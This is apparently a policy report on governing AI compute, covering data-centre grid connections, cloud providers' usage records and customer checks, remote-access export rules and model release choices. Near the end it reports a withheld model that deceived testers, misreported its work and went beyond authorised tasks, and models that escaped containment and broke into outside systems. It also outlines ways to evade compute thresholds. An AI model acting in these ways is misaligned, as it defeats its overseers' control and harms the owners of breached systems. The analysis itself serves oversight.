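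Companies will not build most of the data-centre capacity in the connection queues. Suppose a firm wants one 300-megawatt data centre and applies in five places to find out which utility can supply it first. The queues then show 1,500 megawatts, of which the firm will use at most 300. Speculators apply too, because a place in the queue makes land worth more to data-centre companies. Applying often makes sense because it has been cheap compared with the value of an early connection. For comparison, PJM, whose region has more than twice as many people as Texas, forecast 30 gigawatts of growth from data centres between 2024 and 2030.

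Grid connection requests can cause problems even when the projects behind them are never built. Engineers studying a project generally assume that those ahead of it in the queue will be built, so they may call for a new line that nobody will need. When an applicant drops out, the engineers may have to redo their studies of the projects further back. The disclosure and deposit rules in Senate Bill 6 are meant to make frivolous requests expensive and duplicate requests easier to spot.

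ERCOT was about to run its first study under the new process, called Batch Zero, which would have worked out how much power each project in the group could have. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every one in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what the agencies had to collect:

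- how each project is financed, including tax breaks
- its expected power use, and any generation of its own
- its water use and cooling
- what it will do about noise, light and traffic
- who owns and controls it

Abbott said the audit was necessary because companies had ignored an earlier survey. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the commission had asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use and received 28 replies. Any project that failed to comply with the audit would be refused a grid connection.

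The order excluded areas that ERCOT does not serve, such as El Paso, and sites that generate all their own power. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero within days. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it hoped the audit would separate responsible companies from the rest. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reported that lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke were advising investors to check when they could exit their contracts. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, thought the order was too weak and wanted the legislature to pass stricter laws. New York had gone further in July with a year-long statewide halt.

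Senate Bill 6 had given Texas something close to an owned permission process, with published conditions and named bodies to apply them. The governor then added conditions outside that process. A company that had met every legal requirement and was waiting for Batch Zero now also had to wait for the audit. The governor's complaint about missing survey replies was fair, but the pause also delayed companies that had replied.

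### Who has jurisdiction over a large load

Grid connections for large data centres are harder to govern in most of the United States than in Texas because they fall under both state and federal jurisdiction. A data centre is a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. It also draws power through high-voltage lines that carry electricity between states, and the same law gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over transmission on those lines.

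On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department tried to settle the matter by proposing a rule that asserted FERC's jurisdiction over connecting large loads to the transmission system. According to White & Case, the department used section 403 of its founding law, which lets the energy secretary propose rules to FERC. The rule would have applied to loads above 20 megawatts, and the department wanted a final decision by 30 April 2026. The national association of state utility commissioners objected that connecting retail customers was the states' business.

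FERC missed the April date. On 18 June 2026 it instead ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders did not themselves change any rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders also did not give the administration everything it had asked for. But one commissioner, David LaCerte, said that FERC would dictate the answers if the operators failed to produce them. The original proposal remains open for parts of the country that have no regional operator, such as most of the Southeast.

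Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes FERC's order to PJM. FERC said it had exclusive authority over how transmission companies study requests for service to large loads, but it declined to rule comprehensively on its powers over the other steps in connecting them. Within the authority it claimed, FERC asked operators to take applications at any time, charge a nonrefundable fee and demand larger commitments at each stage. Applicants should disclose duplicate requests and sign agreements that make them pay for upgrades even if they never use them. Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days.

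PJM soon ran into the limits set by state authority. It expects a power shortage from 2027, and its July 2026 capacity auction, which pays generators to be available in a later year, secured 6,831 megawatts less than it needed. That month its board proposed a plan under which large new loads that did not bring matching new generation would lose power first in an emergency.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate between customers, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM kept a registry, opened on 12 October, where utilities must report large customers. It can therefore see where those customers are but cannot decide which to cut off first. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes commissioner David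 Rosner, who agreed that data centres without a critical function should lose power before ordinary customers but wanted state regulators to write that rule. Because PJM covers many states, it could have to apply different rules in the same emergency.

The other dispute is over who pays for new capacity. PJM wants to buy up to 6,831 megawatts in a special procurement, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, the full amount would cost almost $1.4 billion a year, under commitments of up to 15 years. On 29 September FERC accepted much of the design but suspended it until 28 February 2027. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that PJM had not shown that it divided the cost fairly between local areas, and that its measure of growth might miss large new loads already in its forecast. On 30 November the Ohio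 Consumers' Counsel and other consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone PJM's regular December auction as well, because they feared data centres would raise household bills (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

The grid operators answered FERC's June orders with separate proposals in November. New England's operator would require large customers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. California's would leave local utilities in charge. PJM proposed to study generators and large loads together in a single 12-month cycle, and asked FERC to decide within 120 days.

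PJM describes its plan as twice as fast as the present process, but it would still take much longer than 60 to 90 days. PJM does not expect to open the first application window until late November 2027. If the cycle stays on schedule, the first applicants will get their final results around the end of 2028, almost two and a half years after FERC's order. Some may be able to start sooner if they accept interruptions to their power supply.

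Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarises an article by two economists, Makholm and Olive, who doubt that FERC's approach will work at all. They argue that regional operators are neither independent nor disinterested where large loads are concerned, and that data centres are already finding ways around them. The second point is easier to verify, since developers are building their own power plants and putting data centres next to existing ones.

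### Data centres beside power plants

A data centre can connect to a power station on the station's side of the meter, so that much of its electricity never crosses the public network. Developers argue that such a site should pay the network less. Other customers reply that the site will draw power from the grid whenever the power station breaks down, and that someone has to keep capacity ready for it.

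PJM had no clear rules for data centres located beside generators, and its transmission companies treated similar projects differently. In December 2025 FERC found that unlawful and told PJM to offer three new services. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) covers that order and the one of 18 June 2026 that upheld most of it. The first service is temporary and lets a site draw interruptible power while the transmission company builds the upgrades for a full connection. The second lets the customer reserve a fixed amount of guaranteed power, and the third lets it reserve an amount that PJM may interrupt. For example, a 300-megawatt data centre beside a 250-megawatt generator could reserve 50 megawatts from the grid and promise never to draw more, so the transmission company would not need to build for 300.

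Under PJM's proposed terms, a customer on any of the three services must show that it can cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

FERC also requires sites that will draw no power from the grid to take transmission service, even if the amount is zero megawatts, which keeps them under PJM's rules. Commissioner Judy Chang worried that these sites would still contribute too little to the cost of the network. FERC postponed deciding whether to add a charge for relying on the grid until it has seen the new services in use.

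PJM used to let companies that generate power on site subtract all of it from the demand on which they paid transmission charges. FERC accepted a 50-megawatt limit on this deduction, not counting emergency backup, National Law Review reported. A large data centre with its own turbines will therefore pay more than under the old rules, unless it is exempt because of an existing contract or because its plant also supplies heat.

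### Generating power on site

A site that generates all its own electricity and has no grid connection does not need a place in the queue, which is why the Texas pause exempts it. It still needs fuel, planning permission and an air permit, so other officials, rather than the grid operator, decide whether it can go ahead.

xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how this works in practice. The company opened it in 2024, before the local network could supply it fully, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in 2025 and said that they needed air permits the company did not have. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one. On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines,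 with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts and limits on their emissions.

xAI wanted grid power too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, requires its board to approve loads above 100 megawatts, and the board approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024. On-site generation let xAI start months earlier than it otherwise could have. In the end it needed permission from both a federal power company and a county health department, and the county gave its answer after the turbines were already running.

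### Ireland and Great Britain

Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. By then EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission network, had effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, where it did not expect to have capacity for them until about 2028.

Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities sets the policy for connecting data centres to the grid. In November 2021 it told network companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a crowded part of the grid, whether it could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce demand when asked. In December 2025 it decided that a new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests, and must make that capacity available to the electricity market. After a transition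 period, the data centre must also match 80 per cent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

Great Britain reformed its grid connection queue because it was full of generators that would never be built. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a replacement for first come, first served. The National Energy System Operator, a public body, now checks whether a generator is ready (it has land and is making progress with planning permission) and whether it fits the government's plan for clean power by 2030. Data centres and other customers had to pass only the readiness test. Their requests grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025, while Britain's peak demand is about 45. The readiness test could remove weak projects from that queue, but it gave the operator no way to choose between a data centre and a factory that both passed.

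| System | Who sets priority | Main criteria for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (proposed rules) | PJM, subject to FERC's approval; states decide whom to cut off first | Readiness, money committed early, willingness to reduce demand |
| Texas | The legislature and utility commission, with ERCOT; the governor in August 2026 | Site control, money, disclosure; then the audit |
| Ireland | The national regulator | Location, matching generation or storage, renewable supply |
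| Great Britain | Ofgem and the system operator | Land and planning progress |

Ireland's rule makes the applicant help solve the shortage, which protects other customers but favours companies that can afford a power station. Great Britain's rule costs less to satisfy but does less to relieve the shortage. An American state could adopt a rule like Ireland's for its own retail customers more easily than PJM could impose one, because of the limits FERC set in October.

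### How much control over AI this gives

Grid authorities can decide how large a data centre may be and when it may start operating. For a developer racing competitors, a two-year delay may matter as much as a ban on the newest chips. Power limits also apply to every generation of chips, although newer ones do more work per watt.

None of these authorities has a mandate over what the computers do. FERC must ensure that charges and terms are reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. A utility would find it hard to defend refusing a connection because it disapproved of a customer's AI model. It would also struggle to find out about the model, since a meter records how much power a building draws, which gives at best a rough hint of what the computers are doing.

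The size thresholds suit the grid but are a poor guide to which AI projects matter. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts would run about 39,000 of the chips, leaving aside cooling and networking. They could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. A site just below FERC's suggested definition of a large load could therefore train a very large model, while the definition would include a large steelworks that does no AI training. A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can also rent computing elsewhere or spread a run over several sites.

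There is a good case that grid rules shape AI anyway, because they affect which companies can build. Microsoft or Google can pay large deposits and upgrade charges more easily than a new competitor can. PJM's fast track for new power plants takes at most ten projects a year, each of at least 250 megawatts, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. That favours developers that can afford a large plant. The five-minute rule probably favours companies that train models over those that offer them to the public, because a training run can save its progress and stop, while users expect an answer at any hour.

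Priority rules for grid connection favour some AI builders. FERC presented its June orders partly as a way to help the United States lead in AI, and federal officials have also sought faster permits for data centres. The British government favours AI openly. It has designated AI Growth Zones, where AI data centres get help with planning permission and access to the grid. But priority rules select companies for their money, location and flexibility, so a careless developer with a power station can still get ahead of a careful developer without one.

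## Cloud providers and the data they hold on AI use

A utility can tell how much power a data centre draws, but the company running the machines, usually a cloud provider, knows who is using them. It has each customer's contract and billing address, and a log of every machine the customer has used. This information, called cloud usage data, covers customers' identities, the chips they rent, the hours they use and their network traffic.

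### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the privacy policies of large and small providers and draws on interviews with six of them about the data they collect. Providers hold customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses from which they log in. A determined customer can fake much of this. Billing records, which show how many chips of each type the customer rented and for how long, are far harder to fake because the provider generates them.

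Providers also measure the power their machines use and the traffic between them, mainly to catch faults. Some record how hard each chip is working and how fast data moves through its memory. A customer could rewrite its software to disguise these patterns, but the job would probably run more slowly.

A provider does not normally see a customer's code, training data or model settings. Its systems are designed to keep staff out, and its terms typically let them look only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines running, or when the law requires it. Because the provider controls the hardware, it could often access this material if it tried, so the customer relies partly on the system's design and partly on the provider keeping to its terms.

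A provider can infer a good deal about a customer's AI use without seeing the content. In 2024, a frontier training run typically ran tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' questions exchanges much more traffic with the internet. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 computing jobs to train software that distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95 per cent accuracy.

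Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary much more. They also warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs it must report. Software with that error rate would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

### Renting chips and hosting models

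Customers who rent raw chips install and run their own software, while customers of a hosted model send questions, called prompts, to software that someone else operates. The model has to process prompts in readable form, so its operator can usually read them too, unless the service is built to prevent this. Operators commonly scan prompts for signs of abuse, and some store them for a limited time. When a cloud company hosts another developer's model, the contracts between them determine which of the two, if either, may look at stored prompts.

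Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that identity checks are harder for hosted models than for training runs. The customer for a training run is usually a large company committing to a long job. A hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from programs acting for people the operator has never dealt with.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models after training and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. These ratings hold only if the operator cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running a model on its own machines.

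### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks and airlines do in their industries. An airline keeps passenger records, checks identities and refuses boarding to some people. Under the proposal, cloud providers would similarly act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

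As a securer, a provider guards its buildings, updates its equipment and keeps customers' work separate. Combined with good practice by the customer, these measures stop most opportunistic thieves, but they would almost certainly not stop a government's best hackers from stealing a valuable model.

As a record-keeper, a cloud provider retains information that it mostly has already. If a model causes harm, investigators could use the records to trace who trained it. The provider could share most records with a government only after a lawful request, and proactively report only certain events, such as a very large training run.

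A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what customers say about their work. A developer might claim, for example, that it used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to require reporting. The provider could test the claim against network traffic, since servers that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. It would need to see the code and data to confirm which data the developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

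Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, may offer a way around this because they contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't inspect. It can produce a signed statement about the program running inside without revealing the program. A developer could use that statement to prove that it had run a safety test, although in 2024 this use still needed validation in commercial conditions.

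A cloud provider can enforce rules by suspending an account, or by holding back a large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Stopping one dangerous model without disrupting the customer's other work is much harder, because the provider would have to look inside the customer's software to find that model.

### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer rules require a business, such as a bank, to establish who a customer is before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to run these checks on customers using very large amounts of compute. Providers would keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, which could order providers to refuse them service. Microsoft had already suggested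 a similar scheme.

The proposal defines the threshold in total operations, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can easily convert chip-hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. The Commerce Department would need staff able to run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules so that customers couldn't just switch to providers there.

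Egan and Heim argue that cloud access is easier to control precisely than chip exports, because a provider can cap how much each customer rents and change the cap later. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies using American chips remotely, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to push those companies towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor.

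A credit card and a company name would not be enough to identify a customer who wanted to hide. Banks investigate risky clients to find the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the account. Cloud providers could do the same for customers who rent tens of thousands of chips at once, because there are very few of them. The check might even catch an AI system trying to rent machines to copy itself, because the provider would require the customer to be a real legal entity.

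### One training run, seen from four places

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. This run is about three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The run is less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US order.

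To reach 10²⁶ in the same 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s, assuming the chips run at 34 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, however, only about 38,000 H100s would be needed, so they must have assumed a slower chip or left a wide margin.

If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 32,000 chips would draw about 48 megawatts. That is just under the 50 megawatts at which FERC suggested treating a customer as a large load. The table assumes that a cloud provider bought the chips and rented them to the developer.

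| Party | What it can see of the larger run | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | An order for about 4,000 eight-chip servers, the buyer and the delivery address | Who later rents the chips |
| Grid operator | A steady 48 megawatts, or about 104 gigawatt-hours over 90 days | The provider's customers, or whether they are doing AI work |
| Cloud provider | The customer, some 69 million chip-hours, and the pattern of activity | The code, the training data and the purpose of the model |
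| Developer | All of these details of the run, and its purpose | What others may eventually do with the model |

The cloud provider's bill alone gives an upper limit on the computation used. If every chip had run at full speed for all 69 million hours, the total would have been 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider could use counters on the chips to find that they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, which lowers the estimate to 10²⁶.

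None of these measurements would show what the developer wanted the model to do, because training consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, whether the data is novels or computer viruses. The developer's intentions show up in its choice of data, its tests and its internal plans. Even if the chip seller, grid operator and cloud provider pooled their records, they would learn only that a particular company had probably trained a very large model, and they would have to ask the developer why.

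A developer can also hide the size of a training run by doing half with one provider, then moving the partly trained model to another to finish. Each provider would see only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the speed of a job as well as its total. Each provider would then notice that the customer was computing fast enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

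A developer can also stay below a threshold by training a model less and having it use more computing power on each answer, for example by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari estimates that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might then need only 10²⁴, which about 320 of the chips in the example could perform in 90 days. The EU and US thresholds count only training, so Ansari considers them useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but inadequate on their own.

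### Privacy, secrecy and conflicts of interest

The obvious worry about these schemes is surveillance. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would apply only to the few companies using enough compute for frontier AI, and would rely mostly on records providers already keep. European privacy law also protects information about individuals much more strongly than information about companies. This answer works for large training runs but not for hosted models, where monitoring may mean reading what millions of people type.

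Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, because a record of when a company started training, on how many chips and for how long would be valuable to its competitors. The cloud provider already has this information, so the added risk comes from passing it on. Regulators can reduce that risk by collecting only totals above a threshold and leaving detailed logs with the provider. But to catch training runs split across providers, the providers must share information with each other. Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on how providers could do this without breaking competition law.

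Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Microsoft has a close partnership with OpenAI. Google and Amazon, which reportedly played a part in the Fable 5 case, have both invested in Anthropic. All three companies also develop their own models. A provider might overlook a violation by its partner or be unusually strict with a rival.

Heim and colleagues would require companies to treat their own AI teams as customers, so that nobody could avoid the rules by training models in-house. That would bring the largest developers into the scheme, but they would be checking themselves, so a regulator would need to inspect their records, perhaps by comparing them with electricity bills and chip purchases.

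Cloud providers largely can't monitor the use of open-weight models, because they have no record of a model running on a private server or a home computer. A provider could have checked the original developer before release, since training the model required a large cluster, but this doesn't help once the model is public. Ansari notes that users can also retrain such a model to remove its built-in safeguards.

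### US law from 2023 to the end of 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report computing clusters that had fast internal networking and a theoretical peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of 32,000 of the chips in the example has a peak speed of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so its owner would not have had to report it, even though a developer could have used it for a training run above the 10²⁶ threshold.

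The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have let the department order them to restrict access for accounts or whole countries linked to malicious cyber activity. Critics thought such broad checks would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and drive away business. The rule would not have required identity checks for American customers, even those training the largest models.

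President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duties. The customer-identification rule was still only a proposal. The department could have continued with it because it rested partly on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but the department seems not to have issued a final rule by the end of 2026.

Attention shifted to Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that trained models for Chinese customers could be a red flag for military use or weapons of mass destruction, Mondaq reported. It was unclear whether BIS could forbid the renting itself. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had understood that selling computing power did not count as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

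The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would amend the 2018 export control law to cover remote use of American technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A Senate version had appeared in December 2025, when Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS that authority but finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

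BIS acted without the new law. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days, 750 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a frontier model quickly.

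The limit applies to the capacity available at any one time, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a job into shorter periods. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share computing work, but a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for answering users' questions.

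Operators must also consider whom their customers serve. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers computing used to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries. A Singaporean firm training a model for a Chinese client could therefore trigger it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers. Cloud companies abroad now have a strong reason to run know-your-customer checks even if their own governments don't require them.

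The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if they contain no generative models (Legal 500, *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). An operator that can't see its customer's code will have trouble confirming that a system contains no such models, and may have to rely on the customer's word and what it can infer from the traffic.

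The legal basis of the rule is open to doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act as if it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery. The 2023 text restricted chips exported "for an entity" from China, but did not say that this included chips whose computing power the entity only rented. A challenger would have a reasonable argument, but the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

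Congress may soon make the argument less important by passing the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that the bill, which was still awaiting a vote in early December 2026, has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. The November rule is already in force, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that NVIDIA told buyers it would no longer sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to a Chinese developer and stay within NVIDIA's limit, but it would need a BIS licence to rent out more than about 750.

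### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the model's risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. It can demand documents from the developer and test the model. The Act does not require cloud providers to report large training runs, so the Commission relies on developers' notifications or other evidence to learn of them.

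EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. Officials can use these reports to identify large data centres, but not to find out who trained which AI models there.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, affects cloud companies more directly. It makes switching providers easier, including for customers unhappy with their provider's checks. It also requires providers to take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when handing it over would break European law. The General Data Protection Regulation separately limits transfers of personal data.

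The EU sets a threshold for training runs but does not require cloud providers to look for runs that cross it. Since November 2026, the United States has had customer checks at data centres abroad, but it has no general duty to report a large training run.

### Who can demand the records

American police and prosecutors can obtain cloud records under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets a higher standard for more sensitive information. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, payment method, connection times and type of service. More detailed logs, such as records of network traffic, generally require a court order based on specific facts showing that the logs are relevant to a criminal investigation. Investigators normally need a search warrant, based on probable cause, to read the customer's stored files.

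These powers are designed for investigating suspected offences, and training a large model is not a crime, so they are of little use to an official who wants to know who is training the largest ones. The 2023 order dealt with this by requiring reports in advance, but its revocation left nothing equivalent in place. BIS can demand records from companies whose dealings fall under export controls, but those companies are only part of the industry.

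Since August 2026, EU rules have let a court or prosecutor in one member state directly order a cloud provider in another to hand over evidence. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. As in the United States, the order must be part of a criminal case.

### When the provider, customer and data centre are in three countries

If an Indian company trains a model in Ireland on an American cloud provider's machines, US prosecutors with a valid order can make the provider hand over the records it controls, even those stored in Ireland. Congress set this rule in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after Microsoft had spent more than four years resisting a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin.

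European law may forbid the same disclosure. The Data Act generally recognises a foreign order if it rests on a treaty, or if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as giving reasons and allowing a court to review objections. The provider can ask the American court to narrow or cancel the order because of the conflict, but the court may refuse. European law offers much less protection for records kept in the United States, and a provider may keep billing records there even when the training data is in Ireland.

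Indian investigators can order the customer to produce its own records. To get the provider's records, they may have to ask the US government for help under a treaty, which can take months. British and Australian investigators can go directly to American companies in serious criminal cases, under agreements their countries have with the United States.

Records may be harder to obtain if the provider is not American. For example, if a Singaporean company has a data centre in Malaysia and a customer in China, a US court may have no practical way to make the company produce its records, and Malaysian and Singaporean authorities must use their own laws. Checking who owns the customer may also be difficult, because China restricts companies from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

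In this case, the United States can use access to chips instead of a court order to seek information. Under the November rule, the supplier has to ask the Singaporean company about its customers before shipping it more hardware. The company can refuse, and American officials can't seize its logs in Malaysia. But if it refuses, it may not get any more chips, a threat that works best on a company that plans to expand.

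## Control over the release of a model

The developer of a model normally decides who may use it, even if the model was trained on a cloud provider's machines, unless a government intervenes. The developer can publish the model, keep it private, or choose something in between.

### Degrees of release

A developer can keep a model for its own staff and software. It can give chosen partners, such as banks or security companies, access under a contract. It can offer the public paid or free access through a website or an interface that other companies' programs connect to, while still running the model itself. Finally, it can publish the weights.

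| Degree of release | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and software | The developer | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Chosen partners | Selected outside organisations | Usually the developer | Yes, if partners connect remotely; a partner with its own copy has to cooperate |
| Paid access | Anyone who accepts the terms | The developer, or a cloud company hosting the model for it | Yes, by switching off access |
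| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Everyone who has downloaded them | No |

Switching off a model doesn't undo what people did with it while it was on. An attacker who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. A competitor may have collected its answers and trained another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on a major coding leaderboard.

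With open weights, the developer also loses control of the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get around them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions). Jailbreaks work on hosted models too, but their developers can add a filter or close the user's account. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

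A cautious developer can start by giving a few partners access to a model, fix any problems, and widen access later. Publishing the weights makes sense only as the last step, because the developer can't restrict access again if new problems emerge.

### The developer's own decision

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

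Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short both on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

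OpenAI announced this a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. If its managers had judged the same results acceptable, no American agency would have had a standing duty to check their decision before the launch.

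### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that shelves a release keeps the weights, and its staff can still use the model to write code, run experiments or help build a successor. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI also wanted its development to be safe inside the company, but applied "an extremely high bar" to models it shipped to users. A model can therefore fail the test for release and still be used internally.

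Rules about release apply only when someone outside the company gets access to a model, so they don't cover internal models, which can still harm outsiders if connected to the internet. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Rai reports that an experimental OpenAI model also got into an Australian health system's database. A release permit would not have prevented an accident with an experimental model, because the company hadn't yet asked to release it.

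Internal use is also harder for outsiders to study, because the thousands of users and independent researchers who come across faults in a model on sale don't have access. The public then depends on the developer's staff to notice a problem and disclose it.

Criminal law applies whether or not a company has released its model, but prosecutors generally act after harm has occurred. To prevent harm from internal models, a rule has to apply earlier, for example when a training run reaches a certain size or when a developer starts using a powerful model for its own research.

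### What binds a company to its own framework

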